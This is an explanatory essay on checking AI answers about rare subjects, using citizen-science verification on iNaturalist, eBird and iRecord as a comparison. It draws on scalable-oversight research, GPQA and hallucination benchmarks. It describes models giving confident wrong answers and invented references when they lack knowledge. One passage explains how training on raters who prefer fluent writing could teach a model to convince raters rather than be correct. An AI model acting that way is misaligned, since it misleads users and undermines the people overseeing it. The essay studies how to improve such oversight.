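# Recruiting specialists to check AI outputs on rare subjects, and what citizen science shows about it

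## The problem and the proposal

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on practically any subject. The companies that build them pay people to judge some of those answers. Many of these people are ordinary raters, who judge outputs on any subject without special knowledge of it. One proposal is to also recruit specialists in narrow fields, such as one family of flies or one branch of number theory, who would see only the outputs in their field. Naturalists already work this way on websites such as iNaturalist, where volunteers identify the plants and animals in other people's photographs, and the hard photographs tend to end up with the few people who know that group of species.

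### A wrong answer that reads well

*Thaspium* is a genus of North American wildflowers in the carrot family. In *What is this*, a thread on iNaturalist's user forum, an expert on the genus described asking ChatGPT how to tell *Thaspium chapmanii* from *Thaspium barbinode*. ChatGPT answered that *T. chapmanii* has broader leaves and shorter, sparser hairs, and grows in wet places, while *T. barbinode* has narrower leaves and long, dense hairs, and grows on dry uplands. According to the expert, the leaves of the two species are the same shape, and *T. chapmanii* has the longer hairs and grows in drier places. The expert then asked about "*Thaspium grayi*", a made-up name, and ChatGPT confidently described its leaves, hairs and habitat.

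Someone outside the subject could hardly have caught this by reading the answer. It is specific and well organised, and botanists do use features like hairs and habitat. An earlier forum post showing off ChatGPT's abilities had received a fair number of likes from people who care about wildlife. An ordinary rater, with less relevant knowledge than they had, would very probably have approved the *Thaspium* answer.

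Davinack (2023), in *Can ChatGPT be leveraged for taxonomic investigations?*, ran much the same test on two marine worms that bore into shellfish and look identical to a non-specialist under an ordinary microscope. ChatGPT did surprisingly well on their colouring, but it got the number of spines on the fifth body segment wrong, and specialists use those spines to tell the two species apart. It gave three pairs for one species and two pairs for the other, while the literature gives five to seven spines for the first and seven for the second. When Davinack asked for references, five of the six it provided did not exist, though they named respected worm taxonomists and real journals.

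Models have improved since then, and invented names fool them less often. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, tested 57 language models on 200 made-up microbe names each and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the answers treated the microbe as real. But GPT-5, no longer a recent model, got 97.5% right, while the worst small model got 8%. Software can also catch a fake name fairly easily. When another forum user told ChatGPT to look for a source on "*Thaspium grayi*", it dropped the claim. An answer that swaps the hairs of two real species is harder to catch, because a search would confirm that both names exist.

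iNaturalist itself went on to use a language model for this job. Scientific American reported on its plan, backed by a Google grant, to have generative AI explain how to tell similar species apart, and in December 2025 it released a demo in which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised volunteers' comments into identification tips. One user, in the forum thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, called the summaries "subtly misleading in ways only an already knowledgeable person can spot". Someone who knows the pawpaw tree well gave an example in the same discussion. A volunteer had once mentioned spotting some pawpaws by their large yellow leaves, and the summary turned this into a general rule that the foliage goes a striking yellow in autumn. Where this user lives, pawpaws stand out in autumn by staying green. On the other hand, the site's leading identifier of *Lucilia*,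 a genus of blowflies, found the summaries in that area more coherent and helpful than the original comments. It took someone who knew the flies to clear those summaries, just as it took someone who knew pawpaws to fault the other one.

### Where human judgement comes in

Companies use people's judgements to train a model, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from a large number of those picks to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The company then adjusts the original model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher with the second model. Nothing in this process checks the facts except the raters' own knowledge. If raters prefer a confident but wrong answer, training pushes the model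 towards more answers like it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that this method and its main alternatives all depend on people who can supervise reliably or at least design an automatic check.

In a document quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes using paid workers from outside platforms to choose between answers and to test for safety. In October 2025 The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, ran a first-person account by a rater whom a recruiter had approached on LinkedIn. The recruiter wanted postgraduates, and the rater joined a programme for "advanced generalists". Such raters are educated, but they are still generalists, and a postgraduate degree in one subject is not much help in checking an answer about the hairs of *Thaspium*.

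Google's contractors ran into this problem in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which follows a TechCrunch report, says that the people rating Gemini's answers had been free to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. New instructions told them to stop skipping these prompts, rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to "someone better". Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help to measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. That is a fair answer about formatting, but it leaves open who, if anyone, checks the parts that the rater did not understand.

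Testing before release brings in more expertise, though often indirectly. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic wrote that it had used only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. It skipped expert probing sessions and other resource-intensive tests with human participants because Opus 5 did not go beyond an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still compared the model with experts, who had averaged 0.221 on a set of virology questions on which Opus 5 scored 0.59. In September 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on difficult requests drawn from real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

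Once a model is in use, people have to decide which of its outputs to look at. Software is the clearest case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human reviewers' comments per line fell.

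### The long tail

*Thaspium* hardly matters to a company that answers millions of questions. The trouble is how many subjects like it there are. The long tail is the name for these many subjects, each of which comes up rarely but which together make up a large share of cases. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day:

| | Common subjects | Rare subjects |
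|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions per subject per day | 500 | 5 |
| All questions per day | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share answered wrongly | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong answers per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Any one rare subject accounts for five questions in a million, so the chatbot could get all five wrong every day without visibly changing any overall statistic. Yet rare subjects together make up half of all questions and ten out of every eleven errors. Random sampling doesn't help much, because a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 500 on rare subjects, nearly every one on a different subject, and checking them properly could take close to 500 specialists.

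The error rates in the table are made up, but some evidence supports the trend they show. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested five models on facts about species in the main international list of threatened wildlife. Average accuracy was 62.3% for vertebrates and 45.8% for fungi, which people have written far less about. The gap was small when the models only had to place a species in its taxonomic group, and much wider on questions about its conservation.

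iNaturalist's demo gives a better idea of how thin the tail gets. iNaturalist started with 1,269,580 comments by 32 people, nearly all of them prolific identifiers. Dropping very short comments and some unsuitable records left 182,287. It then kept only species with at least 50 comments from at least three people, and there were 173 of those, with 44,049 comments between them. Roughly 138,000 comments fell away in that last stretch, presumably most of them about species that individually missed the bar. More than a million remarks by some of the site's most active people were enough to cover fewer than 200 species.

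A rule can also work almost all the time and still fail on rare cases. In the forum discussion of the demo, an amateur gave an example involving *Hippodamia convergens*, a common North American ladybird. The AI-written tip was to look for two converging lines just behind the head. The amateur confirmed the records in a batch that showed clear lines, then learned that two other species can have the same lines. *H. convergens* has over a hundred times as many records as either, so the amateur reckoned, correctly, that mistakes that evening were unlikely. But any record of a rarer species confirmed by mistake would have been filed under the common species' name, where nobody would look for it.

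### Scalable oversight and the sandwich test

AI researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems when their outputs are too many or too difficult for people to check directly. Bodkin and colleagues trace the history of both problems, volume and difficulty. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

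The *Thaspium* answer fits neither description very well. It is short, and a person who knew the genus could correct it straight away, but getting it to that person was difficult. Yin and colleagues make a related point about harder questions that cross several fields. Even the best experts know one narrow area, they argue, so no single person can check the whole answer.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a test, now called sandwiching, for whether a method of scalable oversight works. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the setup, in which the model's ability falls between that of lay people and experts. The model knows more than the lay people but, used in the obvious way, does clearly worse than the experts. The researchers give the lay people a method for getting good work out of the model, and the lay people try, over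 several attempts, to do the task reliably with it. The researchers then judge the method by how close the results come to what expert supervision achieves, change the method, and repeat the test.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People simply chatted with an imperfect language model while answering two sets of hard questions, and this worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who ask an AI for software in everyday language and cannot judge the code they get.

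Sandwiching tests ways to manage without experts, but it needs experts to judge whether they worked. That is fine for a couple of well-chosen tasks, but the problem across 100,000 rare subjects is a lack of experts. Sandwiching also assumes that experts outperform the model, which is no longer true on some tasks. On the virology questions in Anthropic's system card, for example, the model scores well above the average expert.

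### What naturalists built

An identification platform is a website or app where the public submits records of organisms, usually a photograph with a place and date, and other people name or confirm the species. iNaturalist covers all living things, eBird covers birds, and iRecord serves mainly British wildlife recorders. Identifiers on iNaturalist are mostly volunteers, and a record earns the site's quality label once more than two thirds of the people identifying it agree on a name. They can give a partial identification, and one user in the *Thaspium* thread advises naming a plant only to genus when unsure of the species and leaving the rest to an expert. Another points out that specialists in obscure groups never rank high in the site's counts, although an identification that almost nobody else could make is very valuable.

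iNaturalist's problem closely resembles the oversight problem. Records arrive faster than people can name them. When the site had about 500,000 registered users, Canadian Geographic reported an average wait of 18 days for an identification. The site was then testing image-recognition software, but the community still had to verify its suggestions. Few users can judge a record of any given beetle or moss. Photographs don't come with the correct name attached, so to measure the accuracy of its records, iNaturalist had to ask more people. In its larger accuracy experiment, reported in April 2024, it invited selected identifiers to re-check a sample of 10,000 records, in some cases up to 100 each. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot is wrong about rare subjects likewise has to ask more people.

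Checking AI outputs also differs from citizen science. Nobody reading a chatbot's answer will wait 18 days for a second opinion, although a company preparing its next round of training might. The naturalists do their checking because they love the subject, and several in these threads were angry at the idea of doing it for a machine. It is therefore an open question which parts of their arrangement would work for frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, and at what scale.

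## Why errors on rare subjects escape ordinary raters

An error on a rare subject can go unnoticed because a company looks only at averages, which rare subjects hardly affect, or because the person who sees it doesn't know enough to recognize it. A British test of wildlife-recognition software shows the problem with averages unusually clearly, because the testers had millions of answers that people had already checked.

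### What an average hides

When someone photographs an organism in the iRecord app, one model works out which group it belongs to, such as moths or mosses. A classifier for that group then suggests the three most likely species. Naturalis, a Dutch natural history museum, supplies the models. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, describe testing them on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species. They compared the models' suggestions with the names that verifiers had accepted before January 2026. Recording schemes appoint each verifier to accept or reject records in one group or region.

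The software's first suggestion was right for 83% of the images, and the right name was among its top three for 89%. The first suggestion was right for 92% of moth images and 87% of butterfly images, but for only 14% of mosses and 10% of liverworts, which are small plants related to mosses. Someone who saw only the overall 83% would not know that the software gets most moss and liverwort photos wrong.

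Errors on rare subjects barely affect the overall score. If mosses made up 1% of the images, getting every moss right would raise that score by less than one percentage point.

Rarity only partly explains the result for mosses. Skinner and Hutchinson attribute the differences between groups partly to a shortage of training photos and partly to how easily people can identify each group from the kind of photo that users send in. Many mosses have to be identified under a microscope, so a photo may not show enough to tell the species. Moths make a fairer comparison because all the photos show the same sort of animal. The software scored 92% on moths when every image counted equally, but 80% when every species counted equally.

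A small invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose there are ten species of moth, and people send in 1,000 photos of them:

| | Common species | Rare species | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Photos of each species | 220 | 20 | |
| Total photos | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Share identified correctly | 95% | 70% | |
| Photos identified correctly | 836 | 84 | 920 |

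Per-image accuracy is the share of photos the software identifies correctly, here 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. Per-species accuracy is the average of the scores for each species. Four species score 95% and the six rare ones score 70%, so the average is 80%. If the software got every photo of the six rare species wrong, per-image accuracy would still be nearly 84%, but per-species accuracy would drop to 38%.

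Per-image accuracy tells a typical user how often to expect the right name, while per-species accuracy is more relevant to someone who has found something unusual. Even per-species accuracy can obscure poor results for one life stage. Among mayflies, caddisflies and stoneflies, the software was right for 80% of the adults but only 40% of the young.

The real scores may also be somewhat worse than these. The test used only photos from accepted records, which leaves out any photo the verifiers couldn't identify. iRecord also sends accepted records to Naturalis each year as training material, so the software may have been trained on some of the test photos.

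A company could in principle score its chatbot both per question and per subject. The per-subject score would be much harder to get, because the company would have to sort the questions into subjects about as narrow as species and then have the right answers for each subject. iRecord had such answers because its verifiers had spent years producing them.

### How often language models answer when they don't know

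The nearest equivalent for language models is AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, the humanities and science. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they were meant to cover facts that only an expert in the field would know. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web, and were told that it was better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly.

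One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and the paper gives 28.0 as an example of a wrong answer. Another question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The right answer is Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County. Nobody could tell from the wording which of these answers are right.

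The test gives each model a guess rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The measure excludes questions the model answered correctly and gives the percentage of the rest that it answered wrongly when it could have responded "I don't know." A separate net score subtracts the percentage of all questions answered wrongly from the percentage answered correctly.

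In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's guess rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions (81% of the 61% it did not answer correctly).

Models then learned many more facts. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis later recorded a best accuracy of 57%, from GPT-5.5, and its *AA-Omniscience* page later showed 67%, from Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, removing the questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

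Three recent models show how differently they behave when they run out of knowledge. The figures for Google's two models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy together with the guess rate or the net score:

| Model (version 1.1) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
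|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

Claude Fable 5.2 knows far more than Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, but it also gives more wrong answers. When it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Carbon does so 11% of the time and Argon 4%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates closer to Claude's for OpenAI's newest models, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

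Chatbot users would see different error rates from these, because the questions are deliberately hard and a chatbot with web search could look up many of the answers. The topics also come from large, well-paid professions, so the test covers obscure facts within popular fields and provides little evidence about obscure fields. The models' poorer answers about threatened fungi than about threatened vertebrates are better evidence on that. AA-Omniscience does show that leading models still often give a precise wrong answer at the edge of their knowledge, even when instructed not to.

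Here too, overall averages obscure differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall, but GPT-5.1 did best in business, and Grok 4 did best in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Larger models tended to get more answers right, but they didn't consistently guess less.

### What outsiders can do with half an hour and the web

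The best evidence that ordinary raters often can't catch wrong answers comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by David Rein and colleagues. Experts in each field wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that someone outside the field couldn't find the answer by searching. To test this, Rein and colleagues gave the questions to other experts in the field and to highly skilled people from outside it.

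*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper that uses part of GPQA, summarises the results. The outsiders got 34% of the questions right, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes found afterwards.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If we assume that people either know the answer or pick at random, the outsiders really knew the answer to about 12% of the questions:

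12% + (a quarter of the remaining 88%) = 34%

The same calculation gives about 53% for the experts, or 65% with the adjustment. The model is rough because people can often rule out one or two options, but it shows how little half an hour of searching added.

If these people worked as raters, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the outsiders would know the answer 12% of the time and guess at random otherwise, so they would choose correctly 56% of the time. The experts would choose correctly about 77% of the time. A company training a model on the outsiders' choices would get a very weak signal, even after paying for half an hour of work on each choice.

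GPQA contains questions written so that outsiders would fail them, so ordinary raters would do better than this on ordinary questions. But the outsiders in GPQA were very capable, had plenty of time, and could see the right answer among four options. A rater checking a single wrong answer doesn't see the right one. The experts' score is also a warning, because they missed about a third of the questions in their own field.

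GPQA is no longer much use for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA's hardest part from its main index in September 2026 because the leading models had practically mastered it. The result about people still stands, because improvements in models don't change how much chemistry an outsider knows.

### Knowledge, time and wording

An ordinary rater might approve a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge to see the mistake, because checking would take too long, or because the answer is so well written that it doesn't seem to need checking. These causes call for different remedies, since more time won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge, and hiring a specialist wastes money if the rater only needed another ten minutes.

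GPQA is strong evidence that lack of knowledge alone is enough to make raters miss errors. The outsiders had time and the web, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything, yet they did little better than chance. Searching only helps people who know what to search for and can understand what they find. For instance, a search on the two *Thaspium* names would only have shown that both plants exist.

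The AA-Omniscience questions are better examples of the time problem. GPT-5 drew them from published sources, so the answers are written down. A patient rater with no legal training could probably find the Arkansas court's decision and read which county the farm was in. But that might take ten minutes, and a long chatbot answer can easily contain twenty such facts, which would take more than three hours to check. Few companies will pay for that on every answer, whereas a specialist might spot the one wrong fact in a minute.

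Raters can also lack both time and knowledge. An outsider would need at least 224 hours to answer every GPQA question once, and would get about two thirds of them wrong. Google's instruction that its contractors rate the parts they understood solves neither problem. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers' comments per line of code fell in open-source AI projects, but this looks more like a shortage of time, since many of those reviewers presumably could understand the code.

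The evidence that convincing wording hides errors is weaker. The *Thaspium* answer and the invented references that Davinack received both looked convincing, but readers might have missed the errors in clumsy prose too, so we can't tell how much the presentation mattered. To find out, someone would have to show raters the same wrong facts worded confidently and hesitantly, and compare how often they objected. GPQA can't settle this because it measured how well people answered questions, not whether a well-written explanation could mislead them.

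Wording is still a concern because a rater who can't judge the facts has to choose on some other basis. If the outsiders described earlier choose at random between a right and a wrong answer whenever they don't know, they are right 56% of the time overall. If they choose the more fluent answer in those cases instead, and it is the wrong one, they are right only 12% of the time. A preference for fluent writing can therefore turn an uninformed rater's noisy choices into consistently wrong ones, and training on those choices could teach a model to convince raters rather than to be correct.

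Ordinary raters may also mark down answers that admit ignorance. On the coal coke question, one model might answer "28.0" while another answers that it isn't sure without checking a table. The second answer is more useful to someone about to design a furnace, but a rater who doesn't know the figure may well prefer the one with a number. Jackson and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most tests also give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

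iRecord gives its users some help here. Next to each suggestion is a confidence score, in red below 40%, amber from 40% to 69% and green from 70% up. Skinner and Hutchinson chose these broad bands because the model can be overconfident, and they found that suggestions with higher scores were indeed right more often. A chatbot's answer doesn't usually come with anything like this, and its sentences about *Thaspium* read just like its sentences about oak trees.

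### Will better models solve the problem?

Models keep improving, so perhaps a company could wait instead of recruiting specialists, and there is a good case for doing so. The best accuracy on the first version of AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in under a year. iRecord's software has also improved a great deal since a smaller test in 2022. For moths, per-image accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and per-species accuracy by 12. For beetles, the gains were 24 and 36 points, so accuracy on rare beetles was catching up with accuracy on common ones. Rare species didn't catch up among mammals, amphibians and reptiles, where per-image accuracy rose more than per-species accuracy. Still, better models can clearly make progress on rare subjects.

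The errors that matter for checking are the ones the rater misses, and their number can fall much more slowly than the total. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Of these, 80 are plain errors that any careful person can see, and 20 are subtle ones that usually take a specialist. An ordinary rater who catches 90% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones catches 74 and misses 26. A newer model makes only 10 plain errors but the same 20 subtle ones, so the rater catches 11 and misses 19. Total errors have fallen by 70%, but missed errors have fallen by only about a quarter. The rater's recall, the share of all errors caught, has dropped from 74% to 37%.

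I've assumed there that the subtle errors don't fall at all, which is pessimistic.

If they halved as well, the rater would miss 10 errors instead of 19, but would catch only half of the errors that remained.

Obvious errors seem to disappear first as models improve. Invented species names used to fool ChatGPT, but by 2026 GPT-5 rejected nearly all the made-up microbes in one test. By contrast, the complaint about iNaturalist's AI-written summaries was that only a knowledgeable person could see what was wrong with them. The hardest part of GPQA contains only questions that most of the outsiders got wrong, and GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. Newer models may miss fewer of these questions, but most outsiders would be no help with the ones they still miss.

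A more promising improvement is for models to say when they don't know. Any reader can easily notice this, and it shows the company which questions to take to a specialist. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon show that a leading company can get the guess rate very low. But guess rates don't fall steadily as models get better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the newer version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, but the rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, rose to 59%. Carbon also guesses more than Argon, although it knows more.

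Caution also has a drawback, since Carbon gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions, and many users would prefer a model that tries to answer. And caution doesn't remove all the hidden errors. Leaving aside partly right answers, about one in fourteen of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with about one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's, and an ordinary rater could not have told which ones were wrong.

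## How identification platforms pass a hard record to a specialist

Specialists can correct only the errors that reach them. iNaturalist, eBird and iRecord each have a way of getting a difficult record to someone who can judge it, and this section compares them by following an example through each. For iNaturalist and iRecord, the example is a photo of a shiny green fly on a windowsill. The fly belongs to *Lucilia*, the blowfly genus mentioned earlier, and many species in the genus look so alike that few people can name them from a photo. eBird takes only birds, so the example there is a raven.

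### iNaturalist: volunteers sort the pile

If the photographer has no idea what the fly is, they can upload the photo without a name. iNaturalist then lists it as "Unknown", and it won't turn up when people search for flies or even insects. Someone has to give it a first name, however vague. iNaturalist's *How to refine observations stuck at a high taxonomic level* compares the process to a filter system. One volunteer finds the record among the unknowns and labels it "insects". Another, who looks through insects, narrows it to "flies", and someone who looks through flies narrows it to "blowflies". Each new name moves the record into a smaller pile, which fewer but more knowledgeable people look through.

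These volunteers don't need to know the species. They don't always get thanks, because a new user who posts a flower and gets the reply "plant" may think someone is mocking them. The guide suggests adding a comment to explain the reply.

The specialist then looks for records on the site's Identify page, where, as iNaturalist explains, people can filter by group and place and work through the results with keyboard shortcuts. Someone who knows *Lucilia* can search for every *Lucilia* record in Europe that still needs a name. People can also search for records stuck at a particular level, such as those labelled only "arachnids". Some of these have a single vague identification and need a more precise one. Others are stuck because one person said spider and another said harvestman, and "arachnids" is the smallest group that contains both.

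If no specialist turns up, anyone can tag one by name in a comment. The site ranks users by number of identifications in each group, but a user in the forum thread *Requesting an I.D* warns that people who sort many records into broad categories can rank highly in an obscure group without being able to identify anything in it more precisely than order or family. This user is more likely to answer people who have checked the specialist's region and profile and waited at least a week before asking.

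Making it easier to ask specialists for help could overwhelm them. In another thread, *Ability to click on top identifiers*, the top identifier of turtles and tortoises reported already getting 50 to 150 notifications a day and said that one-click requests would make it impossible to keep up. Having to type a specialist's name limits how many requests they get.

### How the votes add up

Other people may have misidentified the fly before the specialist finds it. iNaturalist combines everyone's identifications into a "community taxon" (a taxon is any named group of organisms, from a species up to a kingdom). The site introduced this partly because some people posted a few records and then left, so other users' corrections never took effect (iNaturalist, 2014).

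The software gives a score to every taxon that somebody has named, and to the larger groups that contain it. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* gives the formula:

score = cumulative count ÷ (cumulative count + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

A taxon's cumulative count is the number of people who named it or something within it. Disagreements come from people who named something on a different branch of the tree of life, and ancestor disagreements from people who named a larger group and explicitly rejected the finer name. The community taxon is the finest taxon with a score over 2/3 and at least two identifications.

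Suppose two people say that the fly is species B, when it is really species A. B scores 2/2, so the record becomes a B and, if it passes the site's other data checks, gets the Research Grade label. Then a specialist says A:

| Taxon | Cumulative count | Disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Species B | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Genus *Lucilia* | 3 | 0 | 1 |

B's score is now exactly 2/3, but it has to be over 2/3, so the record drops back to the genus. One specialist can therefore undo a mistake that two people made. iNaturalist says the formula slightly favours dissent because dissenters are often correct.

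Getting the right name accepted is much harder. With four votes for A and two for B, A scores 4/6, which is again exactly 2/3. A fifth vote brings it to 5/7, or about 71%, and A wins. So the specialist needs four more people to agree. In general, if *w* people have given the wrong species, the right one needs more than 2*w* votes:

| Votes for the wrong species | Correct votes needed to remove it | Correct votes needed to establish the right species |
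|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |

With three wrong votes, a lone specialist can't even remove the wrong name, because B would still score 3/4.

For an obscure genus, there may not be five people on the site who can tell A from B. The specialist can instead try to persuade the two people who got it wrong. If both switch to A, it wins with all three votes. If both withdraw, the specialist needs just one other person to agree. But if one switches and the other never replies, A has two votes out of three, which is not enough.

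Specialists therefore spend time asking others to change their votes after they have already identified the organism. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a forum thread about a December 2025 survey of identifiers, one user said that many prolific identifiers tag others to switch their votes, and that the algorithm should do this work instead. Another user pointed to a project that gathers disputed records, typically with two people against one, and said it held over half a million. Some of those records are junk, but that still leaves many disagreements to settle by hand. The formula also gives a specialist's vote the same weight as a beginner's, which some users would like to change.

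The opposite problem is that people agree too easily. If the specialist is the first to name the fly, the photographer can click "agree", and two votes out of two are enough for Research Grade. Another user in the same thread complained that most of the records they identify reach Research Grade this way, on one expert's opinion, although experts sometimes make mistakes. Some identifiers delete their own identification once the observer has copied it, or tick a box to mark the record as still needing work. But many of the busiest have turned off notifications about agreements, so they don't see when an observer has copied them.

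### When a correction gets in the way

Ancestor disagreements can keep a record from ever reaching the specialist. Suppose the photographer picks species B from the site's image-recognition suggestions. A second person can see that it isn't B but doesn't know the genus, so they choose the blowfly family and click the option to disagree. A third person recognises the genus and labels the fly *Lucilia*.

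Two people have now placed the fly in *Lucilia*, counting the one who said B. But the software also counts the second person's disagreement against the genus, so *Lucilia* scores 2 ÷ (2 + 0 + 1) = 2/3 and fails. The record stays at the family level, so a specialist who filters for *Lucilia* won't see it.

The second person may not have meant to reject *Lucilia*, but the software treats their vote as a disagreement with everything between the family and species B. If the vote had counted only against B, *Lucilia* would have scored 2/2 and the record would have moved on to the specialist. In a 2019 post, *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements*, iNaturalist staff acknowledged that people more often mean to reject only the most specific name, and planned to let them choose between the two meanings. Years later, a staff member replied under the post that there were no plans to change how disagreements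 work. The broader meaning is useful because it lets people stop a record from getting a more precise name than the photo can support.

Experts cause this problem too. A user in *Blog Post Discussion* described specialists who find that image-recognition software has identified a record as their genus in a region where that genus doesn't live. They know the identification is wrong, but they don't know the local wildlife well enough to correct it. They choose a broad group they are sure of, and that vote then counts against anyone who later suggests a better identification.

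### eBird: a filter picks the record and a reviewer decides

eBird uses automatic filters to pick out records for expert attention. Volunteers who know the local birds write a filter for each region, setting the highest count expected for each species at each time of year. The filter flags any report above that number. In eBird's example of Lubbock County, Texas, the filter accepts a report of up to ten Chihuahuan Ravens but flags even one Common Raven at any time of year. It flags a single Barn Swallow only in the colder months.

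Suppose a birder in Lubbock reports a Common Raven. The record is unusual there, and it is hard to check because the bird looks very similar to a Chihuahuan Raven. eBird asks the birder for details, which can include a description, a photo or a sound recording. The record then goes into the region's review queue, hidden from the public. A volunteer reviewer whom eBird has appointed for the area examines the evidence and may email the birder for more. If the reviewer accepts the record, it becomes public. Otherwise the reviewer marks it "Unconfirmed", and only the birder can see it. The reviewer can't change what the birder entered.

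A well-documented record may take seconds to judge but still wait a week or two. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and the queue shows the newest records first, so older ones can go unreviewed for a long time.

Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, reported that eBird had just passed half a billion observations. Reviewers had examined almost 23 million of them since 2002, or roughly one in 22, and had spent more than 190,000 hours doing so, about half a minute on each. They were accepting 57% of the records they evaluated. The filters were clearly picking out doubtful records, although many of the other 43% may have been correct sightings with too little evidence. The figures don't include the number of mistakes among the roughly 95% of observations that no reviewer examined.

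A good filter also accounts for common mistakes. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies explains that editors may tighten the filter for the Red-headed Woodpecker during big public counts, because many beginners mistake the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker for it. Whenever an editor changes a filter, eBird rechecks all the region's old records, so a birder can get an email about a sighting from years ago.

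Filters are also fairly coarse. eBird's *Maine's Filters* describes one statewide filter and nine regional ones, drawn largely along county lines. Where birds live depends on habitat, but a marsh and a dry hillside in the same county may share a filter. A filter editor interviewed by the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources would like filters based on habitat but doubts they are feasible because habitats are so fragmented.

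### iRecord: rules give advice and a verifier decides

Suppose the photographer of the fly is in Britain and submits the photo to iRecord as species B. The record starts out as "Unconfirmed: Not reviewed". A set of automatic rules called Record Cleaner then checks how hard the species is to identify, whether it is known from that area and whether it is active at that time of year. The distribution check works at a scale of 10 km, according to the documentation for Indicia's *Record Cleaner module*, part of the software behind iRecord.

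Experts from national recording schemes wrote the original rules. According to the Biological Records Centre's *Record Cleaner Rule File Descriptions*, every set of rules must include a rating of how hard its species are to identify, while the other kinds of rule are optional. iRecord can therefore flag the fly because people often misidentify such flies, even if its location and date are not unusual.

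iRecord tells the recorder about the flag and shows it to the verifier, but never rejects a record automatically. The rules can also change with experience. If verifiers keep accepting a species in a new area, iRecord stops flagging it there as out of range.

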